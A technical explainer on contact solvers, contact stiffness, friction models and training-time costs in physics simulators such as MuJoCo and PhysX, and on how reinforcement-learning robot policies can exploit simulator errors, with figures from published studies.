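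Each iteration of MuJoCo's Newton solver sets up and solves a system of linear equations that includes the couplings between all the contacts, then searches for the best distance to move towards the solution. The solver repeats this because contacts can switch between sticking, sliding and separating. For the squeezed block, one iteration gives the exact answer for any value of a, provided neither contact switches. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the solver is also named.

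Each iteration of the Newton method takes more computation, and the method also needs contacts that yield slightly under load. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the amount of yielding MuJoCo adds has no physical justification and only makes the equations easier to solve. Extra iterations cannot remove that error, because it is part of the contact model.

Many engines that use projected Gauss-Seidel replace the circular limit on friction with a square one, a model error that permits up to 41% more friction along the diagonals. Le Lidec and colleagues saw a sliding cube veer off its straight path as a result. A policy could learn to push along a diagonal for extra grip, and it would get that grip every time even if the solver fully converged.

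### Walking robots and gripping hands

Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated a walking quadruped, Solo-12, with each solver. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of solver hardly affected how well the robot kept its target speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the robot's speed differed between solvers. Most of the difference arose because the contact models approximate sliding differently, but projected Gauss-Seidel also sometimes failed to converge. The robot's controller planned its motion from a model and was not trained in any of these simulators, so the experiment concerns accuracy and does not test exploitation.

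Flat-ground walking is easy for a solver because the feet barely affect each other. With bent knees, a push on one foot folds that leg more than it moves the body, so *a* is small. In a grasp, every force passes through a light object, which brings *a* close to 1, and the contacts are often redundant. Abuelsamen notes that none of the surveyed papers reports how deeply a fingertip sinks into an object it is gripping, so the size of the leftover error is unknown in the case where, in theory, it should be large.

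Walking is not easy to simulate in every engine, however. In *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues trained humanoids to run in an engine that treats each limb as a separate body. The solver must calculate the joint forces that hold the limbs together as well as the contact forces, so the forces across the whole robot depend on one another. They found Gauss-Seidel methods less effective than Krylov methods, which work on all the equations together and made the joints stiff enough for realistic gaits. They give no figures for this comparison.

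### The case for fewer iterations

MuJoCo's documentation for MuJoCo XLA advises users to cut solver iterations until they are "just low enough that the simulation remains stable", on the grounds that accurate forces matter less in reinforcement learning, where domain randomization often adds noise to the physics anyway. According to the same documentation, the Newton solver often needs only one iteration. Liang and colleagues similarly used the fewest linear iterations that kept their simulation stable, and their humanoids learned to run in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

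The advice is reasonable for a walking robot in MuJoCo. If training varies friction by 30%, a 1% error in the contact forces hardly matters. The older MuJoCo manual's finding that ten Gauss-Seidel sweeps are enough for typical robots also supports it.

But stability is a poor test of accuracy. A simulated grasp can be badly wrong without becoming unstable, because the fingers may just sink into the object. Randomization is also a weaker defence than the advice implies. It usually varies physical quantities such as mass and friction, while every copy of the robot runs on the same solver, which stops before it converges. The policy cannot predict a random friction value, but the solver's error depends on what the robot does, and training can find actions that cause it.

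*PolySim* partly supports this objection. The Isaac Gym policy that mostly failed in MuJoCo had been trained with domain randomization, and one trained the same way in Isaac Sim did no better. The low scores show that randomization did not cover the differences between the engines, but how much the solver contributed is unclear because the engines differ in much more than their solvers.

MuJoCo's developers are more cautious in their documentation for MuJoCo Warp, a newer version for NVIDIA processors. They expect the default iteration limits to perform reasonably, and warn that cutting them too far can stop the solver from converging and make the simulation inaccurate or unstable. Their advice is more cautious because this version stops early once every copy of the simulation has converged, so a high limit adds less computing time.

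I would not carry the advice over from MuJoCo's Newton solver to a hand simulated with four sweeps of Gauss-Seidel.

 The Newton solver handles the coupling within each iteration, while Gauss-Seidel depends on repeated sweeps to work it out.

### What trained policies did

Assembly is the best place to look for exploitation of contact errors, because the gaps between parts are so small. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) simulated robots screwing nuts onto bolts in Isaac Gym. One nut and bolt initially generated about 16,000 contacts. A Gauss-Seidel solver would have been far too slow for that many because it updates contacts in sequence, so they used a Jacobi solver, which updates them all in parallel from the previous iteration's values. It needed 8 substeps of 64 iterations for every sixtieth of a second of simulated time.

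Narang and colleagues therefore reduced the number of contacts first. They grouped neighbouring contacts with similar surface directions into patches, prioritised the deepest overlaps, and discarded most of the rest. They could do this because a few forces can produce the same total push and twist as many. With about 300 contacts left, Gauss-Seidel was stable with one substep of 16 iterations, or 16 passes instead of 512. Judging by the worked example, removing near-duplicate contacts should also remove some of the errors that shrink most slowly, because two neighbouring contacts that push the same bodies in the same direction have an a close to 1.

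Narang and colleagues write that learning agents commonly "reveal and exploit" a simulator's inaccuracies, and they treat successful training as qualitative evidence that their simulator is robust. This evidence is as weak as a training curve. They also found that contact forces during the policies' runs were consistent with published real-world values, which is more convincing. They used between 4 and 50 position iterations, depending on the scene, but did not report how changing the number affected a policy's behaviour.

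*IndustReal* (2023), another study of robotic assembly, addresses exploitation of inaccurate collisions during learning. After each simulated attempt to insert a peg, its software measured the deepest overlap between the parts and excluded the attempt from the policy update if the overlap exceeded 1 millimetre. The most effective version also weighted the remaining attempts by their overlap. Its success rate stayed between 84.9% and 87.6%, whatever limit the researchers set on overlap in the test episodes they counted. This is direct evidence about exploitation, but it doesn't test the effect of extra solver iterations because the method did not change the solver.

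*Midas* (2022) compared peg insertion in Bullet with the same task in a simulator that prevents bodies from intersecting. After about 20 rounds of training, the policy succeeded over 90% of the time in the intersection-free simulator and about 75% of the time in Bullet. In many of the Bullet successes, the peg visibly cut into the container. Some of those attempts would presumably have failed with solid parts, which would make them exploitation. But the two simulators differ throughout, so the comparison cannot show how much overlap extra solver iterations in Bullet would have prevented.

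Only one experiment here varies the iteration count, and its result is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues placed the can from their benchmark in its basket at 300 different poses, without a robot, and ran PhysX. With 10 position iterations and 1 velocity iteration, the engine threw the can out of place in 91% of cases, at a typical speed of 8.77 metres per second. With 32 position iterations and 8 velocity iterations, it did so in 90% of cases, at a typical speed of 16.78 metres per second.

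The extra iterations only enforced PhysX's false contact more thoroughly. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 0.1 metres per second stopped the throwing completely. The test involved no learning, but more iterations would have helped a policy that earned reward by throwing objects this way.

### Testing a policy at higher iteration counts

An engineer can measure the exploitation gap for this setting by running a trained policy at its original iteration count and again at a much higher one. Doubling the count is not enough. In the table above, going from four sweeps to eight reduces the remaining error only from 92% to 85% when a is 0.99. The policy's return would hardly change, and the engineer might conclude that the solver had already converged. Counts of 4, 16, 64 and 256 would show much more clearly how the return depends on the iteration count.

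A quicker check is to switch solvers while keeping the same contact model. MuJoCo allows this because its standard version includes both projected Gauss-Seidel and Newton solvers. In PhysX, raising the iteration count with the temporal Gauss-Seidel solver also divides the timestep more finely, so part of the resulting difference comes from integration error.

The engineer should record penetration as well as return during these runs. Narang and colleagues' 4-millimetre peg has a clearance of 0.104 millimetres, so an overlap of a tenth of a millimetre could turn a jammed peg into a successful insertion. If a policy's successes depend on overlaps of that size and disappear at 256 iterations, the policy was exploiting errors left by stopping the solver too early. If the overlaps persist, the cause is more likely the contact model or the collision geometry.

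## Should simulated contacts be stiffer, softer or more slippery than real ones?

Simulated contacts should usually match real ones, because no direction of error is safe for every task. Low friction makes running harder but makes it easier to slide a peg into a hole. Stiff contact reduces overlap between simulated objects, but a policy trained only on stiff ground may fall on a soft mat. An engineer who doesn't know the real value should work out what the policy could gain from each error, then pick the value that makes the task harder.

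### How deep a contact rests

Compliant contact treats touching bodies as slightly soft. In its simplest form, the spring model used earlier, a body pressed down with force F settles at depth F/K, where K is the stiffness. For a given force, the depth therefore depends only on the stiffness chosen for the simulation. With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a body pressed down with 100 newtons settles 1 millimetre deep.

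MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact on the grounds that all real materials deform and that designers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. The argument holds if the simulated overlap is about as deep as the real dent, but MuJoCo's default settings do not describe any particular material.

For a single contact, MuJoCo approximately follows the equation

a₁ + d·(b·v + k·r) = (1 − d)·a₀

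Here r is the overlap and v is the speed at which it grows. The bodies accelerate towards each other at a₁, and would do so at a₀ without a force at this contact. The stiffness k and damping b belong to a virtual spring, and the impedance d, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the contact can resist.

Users control these numbers through two parameters. The first, solimp, sets the impedance, which by default rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at an overlap of 1 millimetre. The second, solref, holds a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ. T describes how quickly the contact tries to remove an overlap, and its default is 0.02 seconds. The default ζ of 1 makes the overlap die away without oscillating. If d is constant, MuJoCo sets k to 1/(d·T²·ζ²). At rest a₁ and v are both zero, which leaves

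r = a₀·(1 − d)·T²·ζ²

The object's mass does not appear, so a coin and an anvil rest equally deep in the floor. A grasp is different, because a given squeeze would accelerate a light object more. With d = 0.95 and ζ = 1, the formula gives these depths:

| Contact | a₀ (m/s²) | Depth at T = 20 ms | Depth at T = 4 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object resting on the floor | 9.8 | 0.2 mm | 0.008 mm |
| 50 g fingertip pressing on a fixed wall with 5 N | 100 | 2 mm | 0.08 mm |
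| Two such fingertips squeezing a 100 g object | 150 | 3 mm | 0.12 mm |
| Two such fingertips squeezing a 10 g object | 600 | 12 mm | 0.48 mm |

In the last row, if one contact vanished, its fingertip would accelerate towards the object at 100 m/s², and the object, still pushed by the other finger, would accelerate towards that fingertip at 500 m/s². Most of a₀ comes from the light object, so a heavier finger would help little.

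Contact settings that look fine when a robot stands on the floor can be far too soft for its hand. A simulated fingertip that sinks 12 millimetres into a small block can push on it in directions that no real fingertip could, and a policy might learn to hold the block that way.

### Why stiffer contact needs a smaller timestep

Like a bare spring, a stiff contact is stable only if the timestep is short enough. MuJoCo's rule is that T should be at least twice the timestep h. With ζ = 1, that is four times stricter than the spring's limit, h < 2/ω. Setting T to 2h gives the shallowest depth the rule allows:

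r = 4·a₀·(1 − d)·h²

Halving the timestep cuts the minimum penetration of a resting contact to a quarter. For the 10-gram object, that minimum is 3 millimetres at a timestep of 5 milliseconds and 0.12 millimetres at 1 millisecond.

MuJoCo enforces the rule automatically unless the user switches off a flag called refsafe. Automatic enforcement can spoil the halved-timestep test. If an engineer sets T to 6 milliseconds with a timestep of 5 milliseconds, MuJoCo uses a T of 10 milliseconds instead. Halving the timestep lowers the minimum T to 5 milliseconds, so MuJoCo then uses the requested 6, and resting depths drop by almost two thirds. The test has then changed the contact stiffness as well as the timestep. To avoid this, T should be at least twice the coarser of the two timesteps.

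Raising d also makes contacts shallower. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the depth fivefold at the same T. But the contact forces become harder to compute as d approaches 1, and MuJoCo caps d at 0.9999.

In September 2026 MuJoCo added an integrator, called "discrete", that largely removes the need for the timestep rule. It evaluates each contact spring at the end of the step, which keeps contacts stable at any stiffness and timestep. If a spring is too stiff for the timestep, the integrator replaces it with the stiffest one that does not rebound. The drawback is extra damping, which grows as the timestep gets longer relative to T. A policy cannot gain energy from this damping but might come to rely on it for balance. The integrator is still under development.

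### More contact points make a stiffer contact

An engineer can also change the stiffness without meaning to. If the simulator treats each contact point as a spring, ten points facing the same way are together ten times as stiff as one. The number of points depends on how the simulator divides up the shapes, and it can change suddenly when a part tilts slightly.

Vuong and Pham (2023), in *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, showed the problem in MuJoCo with a box on a slope. They built the slope so that the box touched more points as it slid, up to 512. A real box slid to the bottom, but the simulated one got stuck because the extra contacts raised the force pressing the surfaces together, which increased friction.

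Their remedy first groups contacts with similar positions and directions into a chosen number of clusters. It then multiplies each remaining contact's stiffness by a factor s, keeping the factors as close to 1 as possible while holding the total stiffness along each axis within a limit. With ten parallel contacts and a limit of twice the stiffness of one contact, every s is 0.2. With this scaling, the simulated box closely followed the theoretical motion.

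Vuong and Pham then trained policies to insert a round pin into a hole. Without the stiffness limit, policies trained with six or more clusters never reached 100% success, even in simulation. With the limit, training with ten clusters reached 100%.

On a physical robot arm, they ran each policy 20 times. The round pin, with a clearance of 0.05 millimetres, went in every time. They also tested a harder part with two pins and a clearance of 0.2 millimetres:

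| Training contacts for the two-pin part | Success on the robot | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, no stiffness limit | 0% | – |
| 4 clusters, no stiffness limit | 100% | 3.63 s |
| 10 clusters, stiffness limit | 95% | 2.87 s |

The difference between 95% and 100% is one trial, so the limit did not improve on the four-cluster policy's success rate. It did allow a more detailed contact model, and the resulting policy was faster. Vuong and Pham observed that the faster policy tilted the pins to find the holes, while the four-cluster policy searched by sliding sideways, seemingly at random.

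The two-cluster policy is the most relevant to exploitation because it succeeded every time in simulation and never on the robot, where it got the pins only partway in. Real pins often touch the hole at four points during insertion, so a simulator with two contacts may have allowed movements that a real hole would block, and the policy may have exploited them. Vuong and Pham suggest instead that two contacts gave the policy misleading force readings during training, in which case the failure could be ordinary brittleness. Running the same policy in the ten-cluster simulator would help to decide between these explanations, but their experiments measured accuracy and transfer to hardware, not the exploitation gap.

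### Contact offset and separation speed in PhysX

PhysX gives each shape two distances, a contact offset and a rest offset. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, the engine starts generating contact points when two shapes come closer than the sum of their contact offsets. The rest offset, which must be smaller than the contact offset, determines where the shapes settle.

The contact offset lets the solver respond to a contact before the shapes touch. *Simulation Tuning* lists a default of 2 centimetres per shape. The offsets of the foot and the floor add together, so PhysX registers the foot when it is still 4 centimetres above the floor. At 2 metres per second and a timestep of 5 milliseconds, that is four timesteps before impact. This prevents a policy from gaining by sinking into the floor before the engine detects the contact, as Cheney's soft robots did, or by passing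 through a thin wall. It does not prevent overlap caused by soft contact. Larger offsets slow down collision detection, according to NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide*.

A wrong rest offset introduces a separate error. *Simulation Tuning* gives a default of 1 centimetre per shape, which would leave two bodies resting 2 centimetres apart, so a peg could never touch the sides of its hole.

MuJoCo's nearest equivalents are margin and gap, whose meanings changed in May 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). An older model with both set to 10 centimetres used to produce contact force only once the bodies touched, but if it is loaded without conversion, it now produces force when they are 10 centimetres apart. Most models leave the gap at zero and behave as before, but a policy's score on a model with a nonzero gap could change after a software update with no edit to the model.

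The cap on separation speed limits how fast PhysX can push overlapping bodies apart, and therefore how much energy a policy can gain from one deep overlap. *Simulation Tuning* gives the default as 100 metres per second in one place and 5 in another, so it is worth setting explicitly. Without air resistance, an object leaving the floor at 100 metres per second would rise about 500 metres. At 5 metres per second it would rise 1.3 metres, which is enough for a policy rewarded for jumping to exploit. At 0.1 metres per second, the cap that stopped PhysX from throwing the can in Zhou and colleagues' test, it would rise half a millimetre.

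A low cap makes overlaps last longer, and a policy may be able to use them. At 0.1 metres per second, a 1-centimetre overlap takes a tenth of a second to clear, and in that time a peg that has sunk into the side of its hole could keep moving down. A low cap therefore suits throwing and jumping, where the danger is sudden motion, better than tight assembly.

### A humanoid on softer ground

Policies can also fail because they were trained on stiffer contacts than they encounter later. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a 100-kilogram humanoid, TOCABI, to walk in Isaac Gym, then tested it on softened ground in MuJoCo. They raised the contact time constant to 0.1 seconds, five times the default, which by the formula above would make a resting object sink 25 times as deep. They also roughened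 the terrain and changed the shape and mass of the feet, so softness was only one of several causes of the results.

The experiment compared three training methods, testing three policies from each over 60 seconds of walking. The policies trained with standard domain randomization all fell within 6 seconds. The second method applied random forces during training, and two of its policies fell, one after 12 seconds and the other after 52. The third method added disturbing torques that depended on the robot's state, using a small neural network whose random weights changed every episode. All three of its policies kept walking, though they averaged only 0.47 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8.

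A trial on the physical robot had a similar outcome. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, the robot fell with every policy from standard randomization, but it completed the walk with some policies from the second method and all policies from the third.

These failures look like brittleness rather than exploitation of the simulator. Policies from all three methods had already walked across a real laboratory floor, so their gaits did not depend on false physics. The standard randomization had varied friction, mass and joint damping, but not the softness of the ground. Cha and colleagues note that simulators often do not allow contact softness to change during training. Training only on hard ground is riskier if the robot will walk on mats or turf, even though hard ground leaves less overlap for a policy to exploit.

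### Friction below the real value

A friction coefficient is roughly the slope at which a flat object starts to slip. A coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to 39 degrees, and 0.57 corresponds to 30 degrees. Assuming a coefficient lower than the real one keeps a policy from relying on grip it may not get, but it can also rule out movements that would work.

Suppose the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the simulator uses the square friction limit that Le Lidec and colleagues criticised, which raises the effective coefficient to 1.13 along the diagonals. If a policy is rewarded for stopping quickly, it learns to twist the robot's feet and skid along a diagonal. From 2 metres per second, the robot stops in 18 centimetres in simulation, but would need 25 centimetres on the real floor.

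Lowering the simulated coefficient to 0.57 reduces the diagonal value to 0.8. The skid is now 25 centimetres long, and the simulated floor has no more grip than the real one in any direction, which removes the exploit.

Now the robot has to run at 2 metres per second around a curve with a radius of 60 centimetres. This takes a sideways acceleration of v²/radius, or 6.7 metres per second squared, which requires a friction coefficient of 0.68. The real floor provides enough friction, but the simulated floor does so only near the diagonals. A robot going around a curve pushes in every direction in turn, so it slips in the simulator. It can take the curve at only about 1.8 metres per second there, and the policy never learns a turn that the real robot could make.

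A circular friction limit at the real coefficient of 0.8 would remove the exploit and keep the turn. MuJoCo offers such a limit, the elliptic cone, and its documentation recommends trying it. The default pyramidal cone lies inside the true limit and provides up to 29% less friction along the diagonals, which is the opposite error. Lowering the coefficient makes more sense when the floor's friction is uncertain, because the fast turn is unsafe if the robot might encounter a floor with a coefficient of 0.57.

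In MuJoCo, lowering the friction of the feet alone may have no effect. The engine uses the larger of the two friction coefficients unless one body has a higher priority setting, so feet at 0.57 on a floor at 0.8 still get 0.8. The engineer has to lower both coefficients or give the feet a higher priority.

For assembly, the pessimistic choice is often higher friction. When *IndustReal*'s policies failed to push a part fully into place on the physical robot, the cause was almost always wedging, in which a tilted part jams against the sides of its hole. Friction holds the part there, so wedging would not show up in a simulator with too little friction.

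### Bounce

Restitution is the speed at which a body leaves a collision divided by the speed at which it arrived. With a restitution of 0.5, a 10-kilogram robot that lands at 2 metres per second gets back 5 of its 20 joules of kinetic energy. If the real feet do not bounce, a hopping policy gets 5 joules on every simulated hop that it would not get on the real robot, and setting the simulated restitution to zero removes them. But zero restitution is optimistic for a policy that drops objects into a bin, because a real object might bounce out.

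MuJoCo has no restitution setting. Its contacts bounce when the damping ratio is below 1, and a ratio of 0.2 gives a restitution of roughly one half. The solref parameter can also set stiffness and damping directly, in which case zero damping gives a perfectly elastic collision. This doesn't work in Newton, a simulator that can run MuJoCo's solver. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the software falls back on MuJoCo's defaults if the stiffness or damping is zero, so a floor meant to be perfectly elastic will hardly bounce.

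PhysX ignores bounce below a threshold speed, which *Simulation Tuning* gives as 0.2 metres per second by default. An object reaches that speed after falling 2 millimetres. The threshold removes small repeated bounces that a policy might use to shuffle forward, but not large ones.

### Giving less weight to attempts with deep overlap

Instead of changing the contacts, an engineer can change what the policy learns from them. *IndustReal*'s filtering and weighting of insertion attempts, which its researchers call a simulation-aware policy update, works this way. To measure the overlap, the software samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and records the greatest depth, D, of any that lie inside the socket's material. If the attempt passes the 1-millimetre filter, the software multiplies its return by

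1 − tanh(D/ε)

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 millimetre, an attempt with no overlap would count in full, one with 0.5 millimetres of overlap would have a weight of 0.54, and one just under the limit 0.24. The weighting matters because the clearance between peg and hole was only 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres, so an attempt could pass the 1-millimetre filter with an overlap as large as the gap itself.

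The formula penalizes overlap only when returns are positive. A weight of 0.5 turns a return of −10 into −5, which would reward the policy for overlapping. An engineer using the method in a task with negative rewards would first have to shift them so that returns are positive.

The researchers tested four versions in simulation, with 5,000 attempts each. Filtering and weighting together produced the 85% to 88% success rates described earlier. Ordinary training, filtering alone and weighting alone all had success rates of 40% or less.

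This is a large effect, but only part of it can come from removing false successes. With ordinary training, the policy succeeded at most 40% of the time even when the researchers counted every success regardless of overlap, so it had not simply learned to force pegs through the socket wall. The combined method made the policy much better at inserting pegs, whether or not successes with overlap are counted. This may be because overlap lets a policy collect partial reward for getting the peg close to its target, which draws training away from full insertion, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

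On the physical robot, *IndustReal*'s policies fully inserted 46 of 60 pegs. The researchers did not run a hardware comparison without the overlap penalty, so this result does not separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the system, which includes a controller that corrects steady errors.

### The missing measurement for robot hands

No paper in Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands reports how far a fingertip sinks into an object it is gripping. Some papers do give a depth, but it was measured on a planned pose or a recorded human motion, before any policy ran. For example, one two-handed grasping method rejects candidate grasps whose total penetration exceeds 1.5 millimetres, but that check doesn't measure how deep the fingers go once a policy starts to squeeze.

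Figures from the simulators' own papers can't supply the missing evidence. Abuelsamen compares three: one for a humanoid dropped on the floor, one for small shapes falling under their own weight, and a theoretical bound for a point mass at rest. None involves a squeeze, and the loads differ too much for the figures to be comparable.

Training doesn't discourage the overlap either. None of the survey's 21 methods for turning an object in the hand includes penetration in the policy's reward. The measurement would be easy to add, since NVIDIA's published benchmark code already calculates penetration depth for its assembly tasks.

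Some policies take overlap as an input, because simulated touch sensors often calculate their readings from it. Since May 2026, MuJoCo's tactile sensor has reported the raw depth instead of an estimated pressure. If an engineer stiffens the contacts to test such a policy for exploitation, its touch readings will also shrink. The policy may then drop the object because the readings no longer indicate a firm grip, and its return would fall even if it had never exploited the soft contact. The engineer can separate the two effects by rescaling the readings so that a given force produces the same value as before.

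## What do finer timesteps and extra iterations cost in training time?

If a simulator's physics takes four times as long to compute, training can take less than a tenth longer or almost four times as long. The slowdown depends mainly on how much of the training time goes to physics. That share is small when a policy learns from camera images, because updating the network that reads the images takes most of the time. It is usually much larger when a policy learns from joint angles and similar readings.

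### A cost model

A training loop repeats a few stages. The simulator advances the physics, the policy's network picks actions, and after a batch of experience the learning algorithm updates the network. If the policy sees images, the simulator also has to render them. Let p be the share of the loop's time that physics takes, and suppose finer settings make physics k times as expensive. A loop that took 1 unit of time now takes kp for physics and 1 − p for everything else, so

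slowdown = 1 + p(k − 1)

The slowdown can't exceed k, however large the share.

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour et al., 2025) reports timings for two policies that learn from images on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Physics, rendering and running the policy's network together took 9% of training time for a cart balancing a pole (Cartpole) and 43% for a Franka arm picking up a block. A k of 4 would therefore slow training by factors of at most 1.27 and 2.29, the values if all of that time were physics. Based on the paper's timings, physics alone took about 2% and 24% of training time, which would make the factors 1.07 and 1.73.

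As the settings get finer, physics takes up a larger share of the training loop's time, so each halving of the timestep slows training by a larger percentage than the one before. For the Franka arm, the first halving would lengthen training by 24%, the second by a further 39% and the third by a further 56%.

### Policies that learn from state

Zakka and colleagues don't report what share of training time goes to physics for policies that learn from joint angles and velocities, but their training speeds can be used to estimate a lower limit. On an A100 card, Cartpole trained at about 719,000 steps per second (1.4 microseconds per step) and a running humanoid at about 92,000 (10.9 microseconds per step). Learning can't take more than 1.4 microseconds of a Cartpole step. If learning takes no longer per humanoid step, simulation takes up at least 87% of the humanoid's training time.

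This estimate is uncertain because the humanoid's network has more inputs, so learning may take somewhat longer, and because the training times may include the one to three minutes needed to compile the program. But the humanoid's whole run took about 11 minutes, and even after subtracting three minutes for compiling, simulation still takes more than 80% of the remaining time.

Training speeds for the Berkeley Humanoid, a small two-legged robot, give a second estimate of simulation's share of training time. The robot trained at about 120,000 steps per second on flat ground and 30,000 on rough ground, where collision detection is harder. If learning took the same time per step in both cases, simulation took at least 75% of the time on rough ground.

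Physics takes a smaller share of training time when the learning algorithm needs more computation. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate recorded human motion using SuperMimic, an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's dynamics and improves the policy by running that model. Training took about 50 minutes for 153 million steps. The physics would have taken roughly 8 to 10 of those minutes at the simulation speeds they report for the same robot on a different task and a similar card.

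| Training run | Physics share | Slowdown at k = 2 | At k = 4 | At k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, from images | 2% | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Unitree G1 with SuperMimic, from state | 15–21% | 1.15–1.21 | 1.45–1.63 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Franka arm, from images | 24% | 1.24 | 1.73 | 2.7 |
| Berkeley Humanoid on rough ground, from state | at least 75% | 1.75 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Running humanoid, from state | at least 87% | 1.87 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

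Even the large factors may be acceptable. Zakka and colleagues trained a G1 to walk on flat ground in under 30 minutes on two RTX 4090 cards, so with a k of 4 the same run would take at most two hours. The extra time is minor for a single run, but it matters more during reward design, when an engineer watches what the policy does, changes the reward and retrains, perhaps dozens of times.

More hardware can offset only part of the added training time. When Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube, moving from one RTX 4090 to eight H100 cards cut training time from about 2,080 seconds to 670, a factor of three. They left the learning settings unchanged, so tuning them might have cut the time further.

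### How much each setting adds

Halving the timestep and doubling the decimation doubles the number of physics steps per action, so k is close to 2, but slightly less because the simulator calculates observations and rewards only once per action.

Extra solver iterations affect only part of each physics step. If the solver takes a share s of the step and the engineer multiplies the iterations by m, then

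k = 1 + s(m − 1)

The share s varies widely. For Macklin and colleagues' chain of rigid bodies, the computing times at 100 and 500 iterations imply an s of about 0.8. A walking robot with only a few foot contacts and iterations should have a much smaller s. If s were 0.3, four times the iterations would give a k of 1.9, and the running humanoid would take about 1.8 times as long to train. Quartering the timestep instead would make training take 3.6 times as long.

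The formula assumes the solver always runs the full number of iterations. Many solvers stop early once the remaining error is small enough, and training time then depends on how the simulator handles thousands of robots at once.

### Waiting for the slowest copy

A graphics processor simulates all the copies of the robot together. The policy needs every copy's observations before it can choose the next batch of actions, so the whole batch waits for the slowest copy.

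If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of reaching a contact problem that needs many iterations, the chance that at least one copy in a batch of 4,096 independent copies does so is 1 − 0.999^4096, or 98%. Almost every step of the batch then takes as long as a hard one.

MuJoCo Warp's solver stops early only when every copy has converged. If most copies need three iterations and the hardest needs eight, the solver runs eight. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 then adds no training time, because every copy converges before reaching either limit. If one copy can't converge at all, the solver may run all 100 iterations because of it. The time a high limit adds therefore depends on what the robots are doing, and is probably greatest early in training, when many of them are falling over. MuJoCo's documentation describes the iteration limits as key to performance in MJX, the JAX version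 of MuJoCo.

*Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver for robots whose joints form closed loops. Each simulated copy stops when it converges, which leaves more of the processor for the others, but the next action still has to wait for the last copy. An adaptive integrator has the same limitation, since a copy that takes many short steps through a collision delays the rest of the batch.

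With early stopping, short timesteps may also add less training time than the model predicts. The solver has less error to correct in each short step, so it may need fewer iterations. Halving the timestep would then less than double the time spent on physics.

### Contacts that could happen

JAX fixes the size of every array when it compiles a program. As Zakka and colleagues explain, MJX's computing time for contacts therefore depends on how many contacts are possible in the scene, even if few occur. MuJoCo Warp discards distant pairs of shapes before doing the detailed calculation.

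Al-Hafez and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated Unitree G1, using one 24 GB RTX 4090. Blocks A to C used a timestep of 5 milliseconds and a decimation of 4, which gives 50 actions per simulated second. Block D used 100 actions per simulated second. The solver settings give two limits, one on solver iterations and one on line-search iterations, which are the smaller steps the solver uses to decide how far to move each time.

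| Block and task | Solver / line-search iterations | Engine | Steps per second, 1,024 copies | 4,096 copies | 8,192 copies | Memory at 8,192 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: velocity tracking, full self-collision | 10 / 20 | MuJoCo Warp | 185,070 | 338,543 | 377,642 | 3.06 GiB |
| | | MJX | 10,649 | 7,870 | 7,574 | 16.60 GiB |
| B: same task, only feet touch the floor | 10 / 20 | MuJoCo Warp | 190,612 | 352,790 | 394,745 | 2.94 GiB |
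| | | MJX | 52,684 | 68,343 | 71,557 | 2.59 GiB |
| C: joystick walking, five contact pairs | 3 / 5 | MuJoCo Warp | 323,233 | 644,162 | 727,907 | 1.96 GiB |
| | | MJX | 130,834 | 201,070 | 220,322 | 1.45 GiB |
| D: older G1 model tuned for MJX | 2 / 4 | MuJoCo Warp | 427,123 | 786,875 | 831,463 | – |
| | | MJX | 232,238 | 341,540 | 325,174 | – |

Each step in the table is one policy action. Al-Hafez and colleagues warn that the numbers are comparable only within a block. MuJoCo Warp ran nearly twice as fast in block C, with three solver iterations, as in block A, with ten. But block C also has a different task, a different robot model and far fewer possible contacts, so the table doesn't show how much of the speedup came from using fewer iterations.

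The only comparison across blocks is between A and B, which differ only in which shapes can collide. With full self-collision, MJX evaluates 502 pairs of shapes at every physics step. Cutting these to 14 made MJX 4.9 to 9.4 times as fast, while MuJoCo Warp's speed changed by less than 5%.

In MJX, self-collision can add as much training time as halving the timestep two or three times, so engineers have a strong reason to switch it off. But switching it off gives a policy another error to exploit, and the self-collision test in *∇Mimic* showed how much the setting can matter. With MuJoCo Warp, switching it off saves so little time on this robot that it's hardly worth the risk.

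Al-Hafez and colleagues also ran mjlab, another training framework built on MuJoCo Warp, on its own velocity task. In the controlled comparison, mjlab used the Euler integrator without domain randomization and reached about 393,000 steps per second with 8,192 copies. With randomization and its default implicit integrator, it reached 313,000, or 20% less. With 1,024 copies, the drop was 28%. Both settings changed at once, so the integrator alone accounts for less than the full slowdown.

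All these speeds come from robots that received zero actions. A trained policy makes and breaks more contacts, so its speed could differ.

Software overhead can matter as much as any of these settings. MuJoCo Warp records its GPU operations so that it can replay them quickly. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a humanoid scene runs at 2.96 million steps per second through JAX, but at 0.80 million if memory addresses keep changing and force a new recording at every step. Storing the data at fixed addresses brings the speed back to 2.67 million. Fixing this problem saves enough time to cut the timestep to less than a third of its original length.

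### Memory

A smaller timestep needs almost no extra memory, because each physics step overwrites the last and the learning algorithm stores data once per action. Extra solver iterations usually don't need more memory either. An exception is MuJoCo Warp's iteration limit for collision detection between convex shapes. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the memory required grows in proportion to that limit.

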